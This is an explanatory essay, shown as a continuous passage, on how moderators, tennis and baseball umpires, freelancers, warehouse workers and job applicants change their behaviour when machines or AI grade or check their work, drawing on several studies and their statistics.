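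Moderators could also learn which kind of mistake the AI tends to make. In Pinterest's tests on adult content, one version of GPT-5 caught 13.5 percentage points more of the rule-breaking posts than a single non-expert moderator, but it also flagged 16.5 points more of the innocent ones. Moderators graded against it would score higher by blocking more innocent posts. When instructed to avoid false alarms, the same model flagged slightly fewer innocent posts than the human but missed more rule-breaking ones. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but whoever writes the AI's instructions would still influence which mistakes moderators learn to copy.

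Copying would also make the AI's mistakes harder to find. Platforms use human decisions to train and check their software, so if moderators follow the AI, its agreement with them rises even though neither has become more accurate. The Indian moderator who deleted every highlighted word was already close to copying the software, and if it had also graded her, it would not have marked her down for this. To find the AI's mistakes, a platform would need decisions from people who had not seen its label and whose pay did not depend on matching it.

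Moderators would also need a person with the authority to overrule the AI. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* calls for human oversight of moderators' performance evaluations and an end to unrealistic quotas. Without that oversight, a moderator in Jeudy's position would keep every error on his record, including the two thirds that Jeudy's auditors withdrew.

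## Tennis and baseball umpires checked by machine

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to work out where a tennis ball landed. Its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm, and a tennis ball is 67 mm wide. An umpire overruled by Hawk-Eye therefore has little to dispute, whereas a content moderator who loses points from a quality score can often argue that the auditor was wrong. Hawk-Eye's accuracy also makes a poor measure an unlikely explanation when umpires change their calls because of it, though it may be the problem when pupils write for a keyword counter. Hawk-Eye's records also show whether the umpires' calls became more accurate. Call centres mostly lack a comparable way to check whether the work itself improved.

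### How players challenge a call

In tennis, a player who hits the ball outside the lines loses the point. Up to nine line umpires each watch a line and call the ball out if it lands outside, and a chair umpire supervises them. If nobody calls it out, play continues. In 2006, major tournaments began to let players challenge these calls and have them checked by Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system. Each player gets two or three challenges per set and loses one only if the umpires were right. A large screen shows everyone in the stadium where the ball landed, and Hawk-Eye's result replaces the umpires' call.

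In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball past an opposing batter to a catcher. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above a slab called home plate. A pitch through the zone is a strike and any other is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, while four balls let the batter go to first base. Since 2026, the batter, pitcher or catcher in a Major League Baseball (MLB) game can immediately challenge the umpire's call. The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which tracks the pitch with 12 cameras, then upholds or overturns the call in public. A team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice.

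MLB had also tried letting the machine make every call and pass it to the umpire through an earpiece. In a 2024 survey, only 8% of players and coaches preferred that system, while 54% preferred challenges and 38% preferred umpires alone (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Baseball*).

MLB took seven years to decide which strike zone ABS should enforce. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional zone that runs from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. ABS uses a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Earlier versions that followed the rulebook more closely produced calls that players found unfamiliar. ABS's calls are therefore correct partly because MLB decided that its rectangle counts as the strike zone, and Wang and colleagues argue for treating such technology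 as the rule itself. For an umpire, there is still almost no gap between the proxy and the target.

### More balls called in

Hawk-Eye recorded some tennis tournaments before players could challenge calls, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) could judge umpires with and without review against the same measurements. Their paper, *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, uses 109 men's singles matches from seven tournaments without review and 589 matches from 28 tournaments with it, all played between 2005 and 2008.

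The records gave the position of every bounce but not the umpires' calls, so the researchers inferred the mistakes. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the umpires must have missed it. If every shot landed in but the last player to hit the ball lost the point, somebody had wrongly called the last shot out. Where players could challenge calls, the researchers used the tournaments' challenge records to restore the original calls. They also checked their method against match videos.

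Before machine review was introduced, tennis umpires were wrong on 0.61% of all bounces, but on 14% of those within 100 mm of a line and 33% of those within 20 mm. Once players could challenge calls, the error rate within 100 mm fell by 1.1 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between matches. A fall that small could be chance, but there is no sign that umpires became careless because a machine could correct them. On non-serve shots, which are slower than serves, errors fell by a more convincing 2.3 points.

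The kinds of mistakes umpires made changed more clearly. For balls within 20 mm of the line, the share umpires called "in" rose from 42.8% to 49.0%.

| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change with review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it in | +8.6 points |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Calling it out | −4.1 points |
| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | Calling it out | −7.7 points |

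About half of the closest balls landed on each side of the line, so the top two rows together work out to roughly two extra mistakes per 100 of these balls. Umpires seem to have made fewer errors of one kind but more of another.

The evidence for this exchange is good but not conclusive. A contrast this large between the two sides of the line would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the matches without review came from only seven tournaments, and almost all were played before the matches with review. When the researchers compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the contrast shrank by about a third and could have been due to chance.

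### What it costs to be overruled

A wrong "in" call is usually easy to correct with Hawk-Eye. The challenger wins the point or, if the ball was a first serve, the server gets a second one. A wrong "out" call is harder to correct because it has already stopped play, and the rally can't be resumed from where it was. The chair umpire has to judge whether the call hindered a player, then award the point or have it replayed, and either decision may anger someone. An umpire who is unsure therefore has a reason to say nothing and let play continue.

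An earlier version of the paper tried to estimate how much worse this felt. Its model gives an umpire 1 unit of satisfaction for a correct call and 0 for a wrong call that nobody challenges. A wrong call that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + c, where c is the penalty for being caught. An umpire who cares only that the right result stands has a c of 0. At −1, being overruled feels as bad as leaving the mistake in place, and below −1 it feels worse. If players challenge a wrong call with probability η, the difference between getting the call right and getting it wrong is:

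stake = 1 − η(1 + c)

Without review η is 0, so the stake is 1.

Nobody can observe an umpire's satisfaction, so the researchers infer it from accuracy. They assume that telling in from out takes attention, that attention is tiring, and that umpires are more attentive when the stake is higher. The calls made before review was introduced, when the stake was 1, show how tiring attention is. If the balls did not become harder to see, any later change in the reliability of "in" and "out" calls must come from a change in the stake. The researchers then solve the equation for c.

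The paper estimates c at −1.37 for wrong "out" calls and −0.90 for wrong "in" calls, where an unnoticed mistake counts as −1. Having an "out" call overturned was thus worse for the umpire than an unnoticed mistake, while having an "in" call overturned was about as bad. The paper concludes that umpires cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls after review began, but that figure applies only to calls that Hawk-Eye overturned. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the average penalty for one rose by about 17%.

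These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The model treats every change in accuracy as a reaction to the penalty, so if umpires had learned where they tended to go wrong, it would count that as dread of being overruled. The October 2026 version of the paper drops the model and includes a warning that the data cannot separate embarrassment from learning, worries about reputation or a wish to avoid disputes.

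Umpires may have learned to correct a bias toward calling balls out. Before review, they called only 42.8% of the closest balls in, although 51.6% were in. Moving objects tend to look further along their path than they are, and a 2008 study of Wimbledon by Whitney and colleagues found that umpires wrongly called balls out more often than in. With review, umpires called 49.0% of the closest balls in when 51.1% were in, so most of the bias disappeared. But if umpires had only corrected a bias, they should have made fewer mistakes on the closest balls, and they seem to have made slightly more.

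Umpires also reacted within a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls "in" than after it upheld one. After it overturned an "in" call, they were 6.7 points less likely to do so, though this estimate is less certain. Nobody had told them to call more balls in, and they were not responding to a formal score, since Hawk-Eye's results did not count in their performance assessments for the first couple of years.

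### A new strike zone and a new reviewer

Baseball provides far more data. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,114,256 pitches that required an umpire's decision, from 2015 to August 2026. In the 1,974 games it covers from 2026, players challenged 8,447 calls, and the automated ball-strike system (ABS) overturned 4,525 of them, or 53.6%. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports a rate of 54% for the full season.

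MLB introduced challenges and redefined the strike zone in the same season, 2026. Umpires who called fewer strikes that year might have been avoiding public correction or just applying the new rule. The published measurements also changed that year, from the ball's position at the front of the plate to its position at the middle.

To keep these changes from looking like changes in the umpires, Lee and colleagues measured all twelve seasons against one fixed zone, the 2026 rectangle. They used each earlier pitch's speed and acceleration to calculate where it had crossed the middle of the plate. Their model also allows for the difference between the fixed zone and the official zone for each batter. For pitches near one edge, it takes this basic form:

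chance of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how many inches inside the edge the pitch was, after allowing for the size of the ball. The number α is how many inches outside the fixed edge the umpires' own boundary lies, so stricter umpires have a lower α. If α is 0.5, a pitch half an inch outside the edge has an even chance of being called a strike. The number σ measures how inconsistent their calls are near that boundary. If σ is 1, umpires call a strike on 73% of pitches an inch inside their boundary and on 27% of pitches an inch outside it.

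Umpires had been changing for years before ABS, so comparing 2026 with 2025 alone would be misleading. The researchers instead projected the trend from the previous eleven seasons to 2026. The boundary of the strike zone umpires called that year was closer to the machine's than projected, both overall and at every edge except the top. Their consistency stayed close to its trend.

The effect is easiest to see in pitches within three inches of an edge, for three common types of pitch:

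| Pitch | Outside pitches called strikes, 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside pitches called balls, 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

These umpires called fewer strikes on pitches outside the strike zone but did no better on pitches inside it. If they had become better at seeing where pitches went, they would have made fewer of both kinds of mistake. On changeups, a slower pitch, they became clearly worse at recognising a pitch inside the zone. The older percentages also exaggerate past errors, because they are based on a zone that did not exist yet.

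The fixed zone solves the measurement problem, but it does not show why umpires changed their calls. Every umpire got the new rule and the new reviewer at once, so there is no comparison group. The new rule left the zone's width roughly unchanged at 17 inches, the width of home plate, yet the outside edge, the one farther from the batter, was among those that moved most. The new definition of the top and bottom does not easily explain that shift, which hints that the rule was not the only cause.

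Lee and colleagues also studied how umpires responded to individual rulings by comparing overturned calls with upheld ones, since both involve a review but only an overturn shows a mistake. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires expanded the edge of their strike zone near that pitch for the rest of the game and left the other edges about the same. After ABS changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to pull the edge in, but that result could be chance. Neither adjustment was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

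### Which mistakes players catch

ABS could judge every pitch, but it can publicly correct an umpire only when a player challenges a call. Players challenged about 5% of eligible calls and passed up many challenges they would have won. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the pitcher's side challenged it 31 to 65% of the time, depending on the distance, while batters did so 19 to 30% of the time. Blum reports that catchers also won their challenges far more often than batters.

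Whether a challenge is worthwhile also depends on how many runs the call is worth. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, from MLB's statistics site, advises that a player needs to be only 40% sure of winning if the call is worth 0.3 runs. That fits a loss of about 0.2 runs for a failed challenge, because a 40% chance of gaining 0.3 then balances a 60% chance of losing 0.2. By the same arithmetic, a call worth 0.05 runs justifies a challenge only if the player is at least 80% sure. Players can therefore challenge one of an umpire's mistakes and let an identical one stand because the call is worth fewer runs.

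Skill at challenging varies too. On Baseball Savant's leaderboard *abs challenges*, the average catcher gained 40% of the runs available from challenges. The best, Jonah Heim, gained 14.2 of a possible 26.8 runs, or 53%. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams challenged more often in the playoffs than during the season, and batters won more of their challenges. An umpire's count of overturned calls depends partly on who is playing and when, so it would be a poor measure of accuracy.

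Selective review also gives umpires a skewed picture of their own work, because they get a public ruling only on calls that someone already doubted. An umpire who often calls pitches just outside the zone strikes may get little feedback on this if the batters that day are cautious about challenging.

### Learning, avoiding correction and gaming

The pattern of challenges helps to explain why baseball's umpires changed in 2026. Batters challenge strikes, and the pitcher's side challenges balls. The pitcher's side challenges a larger share of the mistakes against it, so an umpire who wanted only to avoid correction would lean towards calling strikes when unsure. Umpires instead moved towards calling balls, which favours the simpler explanation that they were learning the new zone. However, they used to call many strikes on outside pitches, and batters would have challenged a lot of those calls,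 so a wish to avoid correction could also explain part of the change.

Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains that before 2026 the exact edge of the strike zone was up to each umpire and varied even within a game. Umpires also tended to give star batters a smaller zone and star pitchers a larger one, and in 2026 these differences narrowed, most clearly for batters. But umpires still used their largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and their smallest when the batter had two strikes and no balls, though the rule is the same for both. They seem to have shrunk their whole zone without losing this habit.

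Umpires' short-lived reactions to overturned calls are harder to classify. An umpire who had learned where an edge lies should still know it in the next game, so these reactions look more like brief responses to just being corrected. They could also be deliberate adjustments that the umpires forget.

Tennis offers better evidence that umpires avoid correction, because they shifted towards wrong "in" calls, which are less awkward to have overturned. It is less clear whether this counts as gaming. A wrong "in" call is also easier to repair, so letting play continue when in doubt may be the best way to work with a machine that can step in later. But by the earlier paper's estimate, players left more than half of the wrong "in" calls unchallenged, and those mistakes stood.

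An umpire who favoured whichever side could still challenge would be clear evidence of gaming, because this would reduce the number of overturned calls without making the calls more accurate. Tennis offers little chance to look for this, since players very rarely use up their challenges. Baseball teams lose theirs after two failed challenges, so researchers could compare an umpire's close calls just before and just after. *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos and colleagues, comes close to this test. According to Almog and colleagues' summary of the paper, umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is unequal.

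## Freelancers and warehouse workers under automated ratings

Tennis and baseball umpires know the rule the machine applies, and they soon see which of their challenged calls were wrong. Freelancers on one large hiring website had neither advantage, because the company hid how it scored them. Amazon's warehouse workers can watch their score on a screen all day, but they need a manager to correct it if it is wrong.

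### From five stars to a secret formula

Hatim Rahman, of Northwestern University, studied the hiring website without naming it. Freelancers there used to have a rating out of five stars, and nearly all had close to a perfect score. The company's software therefore had trouble telling which freelancers to suggest to a client, Rahman explains in *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021).

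*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) describes a large online labour market where clients rated freelancers from one to five stars on six criteria. Skills and quality of work counted for 20% each, and availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation for 15% each. The software's only role was to calculate each freelancer's overall rating, an average across projects weighted by what each project cost.

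In six years, the share of workers who received five stars rose from 33% to 85%. To find out whether the work had improved, researchers trained a model to predict star ratings from early written comments, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become warmer, but by much less than the ratings had risen. More than half of the rise came from clients lowering their standards. Some clients feared retaliation, and others didn't want to harm a freelancer's prospects.

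Freelancers also pushed ratings up. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022), which describes research by Rahman and Lindsey Cameron, reports that some demanded five stars before starting a job, and others offered a discount for a high rating.

For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) spent over three years studying freelancers rated by a company that replaced its inflated rating with one whose formula it kept secret. The study drew on interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user. When a project ended, some freelancers' scores went up, some stayed the same, and some went down although nothing seemed to have gone wrong. One of the highest-rated freelancers compared it to getting a grade in a class "based on criteria you didn't know about". Freelancers could not appeal or get more information. Because of the secrecy, they also couldn't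 tell whether an AI was grading them or the company had just switched to a more complicated average.

### Experimenting or holding back

Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others restricted what they did on the platform.

Turning down work can make sense even when a freelancer's score is a simple average. Suppose a freelancer has ten ratings, all five stars. Another five would change nothing, but a three would lower the average to 4.82, so a new client can only hurt the score. A freelancer with ten ratings averaging 4.0 has more reason to take the job, because a five would raise the average to 4.09.

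This suggests that the best freelancers would hold back and weaker ones would experiment. Rahman found that their responses also depended on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen. Freelancers who relied on it and had seen a drop tried, for example, to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, at the risk of having their accounts suspended. The company earned nothing from those deals. Freelancers who didn't rely on the platform looked for other ways to find work, though no other platform gave the same access to clients. A drop probably matters so much because people learn from it that their score can fall for no visible reason.

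Rahman's earlier thesis, *Invisible cages* (2019), called the freelancers' behaviour "superstitious reactivity" because they could never verify whether anything they did had affected their success. For example, Kellogg Insight reports that some freelancers asked a trusted client to split one project into several contracts so that the client could give them several high ratings.

Splitting a project into smaller contracts can raise a freelancer's average rating, depending on the formula. Suppose a freelancer's only rating is three stars for a $1,000 project, and the next client, also paying $1,000, would give five stars. A single contract would bring a simple average to 4.0, while five $200 contracts, each rated five stars, would bring it to 4.67. If the formula weights ratings by contract value, as the one in *Reputation Inflation* did, the average is 4.0 either way. A freelancer who doesn't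 know the formula could split contracts for years without learning whether it helps.

Other freelancers cancelled jobs that were going badly, losing the pay but avoiding the rating. Some drivers on a ride-hailing platform refused passengers who seemed likely to rate them poorly. Refusing protects the driver from an unfair customer, but the customer doesn't get a ride and the platform has no record of what went wrong.

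### How scans become a rate

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied Amazon's American warehouses through three online communities and interviews with 16 workers, each from a different warehouse. They had no access to the buildings or to Amazon's software, so their account of the score comes from the workers.

The score, which workers call their rate, is the number of tasks they complete per hour. The count is simple and automated, but software also decides which items a worker should fetch. Workers scan their badges at the start of a shift, which records who is at each station. Products, shelves and containers have barcodes too, and the software records every scan and the time since the last one. According to the online discussions, new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, must pick over 200 an hour. In peak seasons the figure is 420, or one item every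 8.6 seconds.

One worker said that reaching 99.6% of the required rate counted as underperforming unless there was a good excuse. On a target of 200 items an hour, that is eight items short over a ten-hour shift.

The count misses any work that doesn't involve a scan, such as restocking stations, clearing away empty containers or training a colleague, unless somebody enters it by hand. A worker who trained others said that, according to the computer, "I'm doing nothing". Heavy, awkward items count no more than small ones. The rate also falls when a conveyor breaks down. Someone who handles 240 items an hour would record only 180 in an hour with a 15-minute stoppage. Breaks lower the rate too, so a picker with a target of 200 items an hour who takes 15 minutes off in a four-hour stretch has to pick about 213 an hour the rest of the time to meet it.

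If a worker goes more than three to five minutes between scans, the software records "time off task", which the worker has to explain to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. Managers can clear the record if they believe the explanation. The system wrongly recorded that one woman had taken an hour's break. She had no trouble, which she put down to being on decent terms with management, but she said such an error could cause problems for others.

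Managers are measured too, by the volume their team handles per hour worked. According to one worker, they sometimes hide hours in the system to raise this figure. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours and its manager hides ten of those hours, the figure rises from 100 items per hour to about 111. Managers can falsify the record this way because they have the power to edit it, which also lets them correct false entries.

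### Which tricks are gaming?

Workers told Cheon and Erickson about many "tricks" for raising their rate or extending a break. Some counted as gaming, but others were closer to common sense.

Warehouse pickers can game their ratings without recording a false scan. A picker whose route is too spread out can sometimes get the software to assign a better one. That raises the picker's rate, but a colleague has to take the slow route and looks slower, so the warehouse gains nothing.

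Workers who shelve stock sometimes scan ten identical books, then put them all away in one pile. This probably saves some real time, because one movement replaces ten, but they risk miscounting. Others scan copies of barcodes from one spot instead of walking to each shelf, and one worker defended this as a way to avoid pointless trips. But Amazon also uses the scans that measure workers to track its stock, and one interviewee said the company considered mismatches in the stock records its biggest issue. If a scan no longer matches what happened to the item, a trick that raises one worker's rate may create an error that someone else has to find.

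Repairing a measurement makes the record more accurate. A worker who enters a code for the hours she spent training people, or who explains that the conveyor had stopped, is asking for credit for something that happened. When two workers at neighbouring stations scan items for each other during toilet breaks, they make the record less accurate, because it shows someone working who wasn't. The false scans hide the breaks from Amazon without changing the rule, so a colleague with no friend at the next station still gets flagged. This is true even if the rule deserves to be evaded, as many people would say it does.

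Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described in 1979. Burawoy worked in a factory where people became so absorbed in beating their quota that they produced more for their employer. Cheon and Erickson doubt that Amazon will stop the tricks, since most of them keep productivity rates high. That seems right for the books, but less so for the slow routes, where only the recorded rate improves. Only Amazon could compare the rates with the number of orders that leave the building.

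### Mouse movements and smiles

*It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) covers monitoring in a wider range of jobs, using 200 Reddit posts from 2019 to 2022 and interviews with ten workers and managers. Most of the software it describes counts things such as mouse movements, keystrokes and idle time, but two interviewees had worked under AI graders that judged emotions.

One worker taught English online, where software assessed her face and movements. It recorded her as smiling for only 17 of 30 minutes and counted a glance away to pick up a prop as a lack of eye contact. Such flags reduced her pay, and a teacher who got them repeatedly could lose the job. Another worked in customer service, where the software flagged her as angry three times in one call, although she says she never gets angry with customers. Supervisors then reviewed her calls, which led to more monitoring.

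The simple counters were easier to fool. Some remote workers used devices that keep the mouse moving, including a homemade one with a fan, a steel bar and a rock. An engineer in India who evaluated chatbot answers as a second job first used a tool that recorded only the time until he clicked submit, so he could finish a task in two minutes and spend another five on something else before submitting it. Under later software, he learned from colleagues that he had to maintain 85% "productivity", but not how the software calculated it.

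A marketing worker in Mexico had a colleague who clicked at random after finishing all her work. This gaming did little harm because the work was already done. A marketing worker in Japan did more harm to her employer. She deliberately slowed down because finishing early would have brought her more work and a higher norm to meet. Sum and colleagues recruited their interviewees with an advertisement about surveillance, partly on forums hostile to employers, so the interviews can't show how common these behaviors are.

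### When the power goes out

A published rule can also produce a false score. The freelancing site Fiverr defines its response rate as the share of first messages a freelancer answered within 24 hours over the previous 90 days. Hasan and Hasan (2026) point out in *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* that this measure assumes the freelancer has electricity and an internet connection.

In July 2024 the Bangladeshi government shut down the internet across the country for about five days. A freelancer who normally gets one new enquiry every three days, and who missed two during the shutdown, would see their response rate fall from 100% to 93% and stay there for weeks. Meem Jahan, who designs websites, had six or seven projects under way and lost five clients, while the two who stayed had seen the news on the BBC.

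Hasan and Hasan analysed 149 incidents, including many ordinary power cuts, from interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Twenty-one did lasting harm, and in 17 of those, a client mistook the freelancer's silence for unreliability and left, cancelled or gave a bad rating. The platform then recorded the client's mistaken judgement but not the reason for the silence. The interviewers had not set out to ask how outages affected ratings, so they may have missed some cases.

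Telling clients about an outage makes the rating more accurate by correcting a false belief about the freelancer. Buying backup power or a second connection is an improvement because it makes the freelancer easier to reach, but not everyone could afford it. Neither is gaming, although both protect the same score that other freelancers protect by demanding five stars.

### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

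In *Episode 511* of the unSILOed Podcast, Rahman suggested that companies favour secrecy partly because it limits their exposure to lawsuits and gaming. Evidence from the hiring website gives some support to the point about gaming. Freelancers who thought they had worked out the secret formula found it hard to confirm their guesses, because the formula had changed or seemed to work differently for someone else. Anyone trying to cheat would have had the same difficulty.

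For ten months, the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied also asked clients for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future clients would see. Clients were more candid in private. Among those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% had publicly given four stars or more. The platform then began publishing averages of the private ratings, without showing who had given each one. These ratings started to rise immediately, while the written comments hardly changed.

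This doesn't prove that secrecy works. The private ratings had no effect on anyone's career while they were hidden, and they inflated once they began to affect careers, even though freelancers still couldn't usually tell who had marked them down. A secret formula that decides who gets work does affect careers, and it lacks the candour of the hidden ratings.

People can also game a score without knowing its formula if they can guess one thing that goes into it. Remote workers, for example, only had to suspect that mouse movements counted. Amazon did not always tell new workers how it tracked them, but they found out from managers, colleagues and online forums. Scoring methods are hard to keep secret when thousands of workers share information, although what they share may be wrong, as with the Comcast agent who believed that her rising voice improved her score.

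None of these studies compared similar people with and without knowledge of the rule, so secrecy may have prevented some gaming without anyone noticing. The harm is easier to see. Freelancers turned down work, wasted effort on tactics they couldn't check, and couldn't learn what a better job would look like. Secrecy also makes errors in a rating harder to correct. An Amazon worker who knows that the software counts gaps between scans can tell a manager that the conveyor had stopped, but a freelancer whose secretly calculated score has dropped doesn't know which mistake to report, or whether there was one.

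## Experiments that tell people an AI will judge them

The hiring website hid its formula from every freelancer, so there was no comparison group of similar freelancers who knew it. Workplaces that adopt AI graders usually lack a comparison group too. They also tend to change other things at the same time, as baseball did when it introduced a new strike zone along with a new reviewer for its umpires.

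Many companies have replaced live interviews with recorded ones, in which applicants answer set questions without an interviewer, and use AI to assess the recordings. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested these two changes separately in an experiment with more than 3,000 real applicants for technology jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to a live or recorded interview. They told those making a recording, also at random, that either an AI or the hiring team would assess it.

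Of the 94 applicants invited to a live interview, 68% took part, compared with about 36% of those who had to record a video for an AI. Most of this 32-point drop came from the recording. Among people making recordings, telling them that an AI rather than a human would assess them lowered completion by only about 3 points, which could be chance. A company that introduced recorded interviews and AI assessment at the same time might therefore mistakenly blame the AI for the whole drop.

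When people are assigned to groups at random, their talent, mood or need for money doesn't affect which group they join. Two large groups should therefore be alike on average except in what the researchers told them, and that must be the cause of any difference in their results too big to be chance.

### Describing oneself to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. The researchers suspected that people expect an AI to value analytical thinking over feeling and intuition, and so describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when an AI will assess them.

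In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task, without saying what the task was. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. Those who expected an AI averaged 6.00, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a person. This difference of 0.44 standard deviations puts the average person in the AI group above about 67% of the other group. People in the AI group also rated themselves as less intuitive, at 4.20 compared with 4.82.

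Four similar studies found gaps of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. In a representative sample of 1,166 Americans, the gap was 0.30. It was larger among younger people, but the researchers tested more than a dozen traits, so this could easily be due to chance. Knowing more about AI or using it daily made no clear difference.

People have nothing to lose by exaggerating in an imaginary application, so Goergen and colleagues ran a version with a real prize, in which 1,789 online workers applied to join an exclusive pool of research participants. Each ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 for people who expected a person to assess them and 16 for those who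 expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places.

The researchers also advertised a real event-planning job on Upwork, a freelancing site. Freelancers who applied to the AI-assessed version rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 4.02 for those who applied to the human-assessed version. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the site. They also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which comes close to asking them to adapt.

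People adapt to human assessors too. In another study, a group that described themselves with no assessor averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. The average was 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI, so the shift from the baseline was more than twice as large with the AI. Whether this is gaming depends on the person. An applicant who has both kinds of strength can truthfully put either first, as people do in job interviews. But someone who claims a strength they lack is trying to raise their score without being better suited to the job.

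None of these studies tested whether people went on to work more analytically. The "behavior" in the paper's title refers to how people present themselves. In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis says, "We become what we believe AI wants to see", but a shift of a quarter to half a point on a seven-point questionnaire hardly supports such a strong claim.

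### Would 27% of the candidates change?

In the study with the baseline group, some participants also described themselves twice, at least four days apart, once for an AI assessor and once for a human one. The researchers then supposed that an employer wanted people who averaged above 6 on the analytical scale. Under this rule, 27% of participants would have got the job only if an AI assessed them, because only the answers they gave for an AI met the threshold.

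The paper reports this figure, but there was no job, and neither an AI nor a person selected anyone. The researchers chose the cut-off, although they found similar patterns with other cut-offs. The cut-off of 6 is close to the average answer (6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the person), so a small change in someone's answers could move them across it.

The 27% also leaves out the people, probably quite a few, who would get the job only under a human assessor. Participants scored 0.48 points higher on average for the AI, but the paper's statistics imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, roughly a third of participants described themselves as *less* analytical to the AI. Much of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since few people fill in a questionnaire the same way twice, and the same inconsistency must account for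 some of the 27%. The share of participants who crossed the hiring cutoff when they had the same kind of assessor both times would show how much.

### Changing what people believe

In the college study, participants also rated how strongly their assessor would favour analytical traits over intuitive ones. The ratings were 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the person, a much larger gap than the one in participants' self-descriptions. Those who believed more strongly that their assessor favoured analytical traits also described themselves as more analytical. This correlation doesn't show that people adapt because of what they think an AI values, since an analytical person may simply assume that everyone values analysis.

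Goergen and colleagues therefore tried to change the belief. In two experiments with the trait-ranking task, an extra group did some writing first. One extra group wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. The other read that it was a misjudgment to think algorithms cannot process emotions and intuition, and wrote down a reason why the algorithm might focus on them. Lower numbers again mean a more analytical self-description:

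| Expected assessor | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 18 | 19 |
| Person | 20 | 20 |
| Algorithm, after the writing task | 20 | 21 |

In the first experiment, questioning the belief was enough to remove the effect. In the second, the writing task reversed it, and people presented themselves as slightly more intuitive to the algorithm than others did to a person. This is good evidence that the belief matters, but the second writing task comes close to telling people which traits to emphasize. Writing also made people more likely to quit. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the extra group, compared with 27 and 28 from the other two. Those who stayed may have differed from the other groups from the start, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

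In a final experiment, participants were told what some employers now tell applicants, that an AI makes the first assessment and a person makes the final decision. The median was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a person alone. So mentioning a human decision-maker reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

### Twenty captions for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) examines people's work rather than how they describe themselves, which is a small part of most jobs. David Almog also led the tennis study, but that study could not show whether people respond differently to an AI judge than to a human one, because Hawk-Eye did not replace a human reviewer.

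In November 2024 the researchers recruited 208 Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 everyday pictures, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The researchers told 105 of them that ChatGPT would judge whether the captions were interesting, effortful and accurate, and told the other 103 that a graduate student would. Under either judge, a caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture, so expecting ChatGPT to be generous was no reason to try less hard.

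Afterwards, ChatGPT (using GPT-4o, which is now several generations old) and three graduate students each graded all the captions from 0 to 9. ChatGPT's grading cost $11.67, while the students' grading cost $6,480 in total and took an average of 54 hours per student. This difference helps explain why organisations are interested in AI grading.

| Average per caption | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
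|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' grade | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The researchers treated pasting as a sign of outside help, often from a chatbot, though they could not see where the text came from. When they asked participants, 13 admitted to using a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would flag any of their captions as AI-written, and 29 predicted it would.

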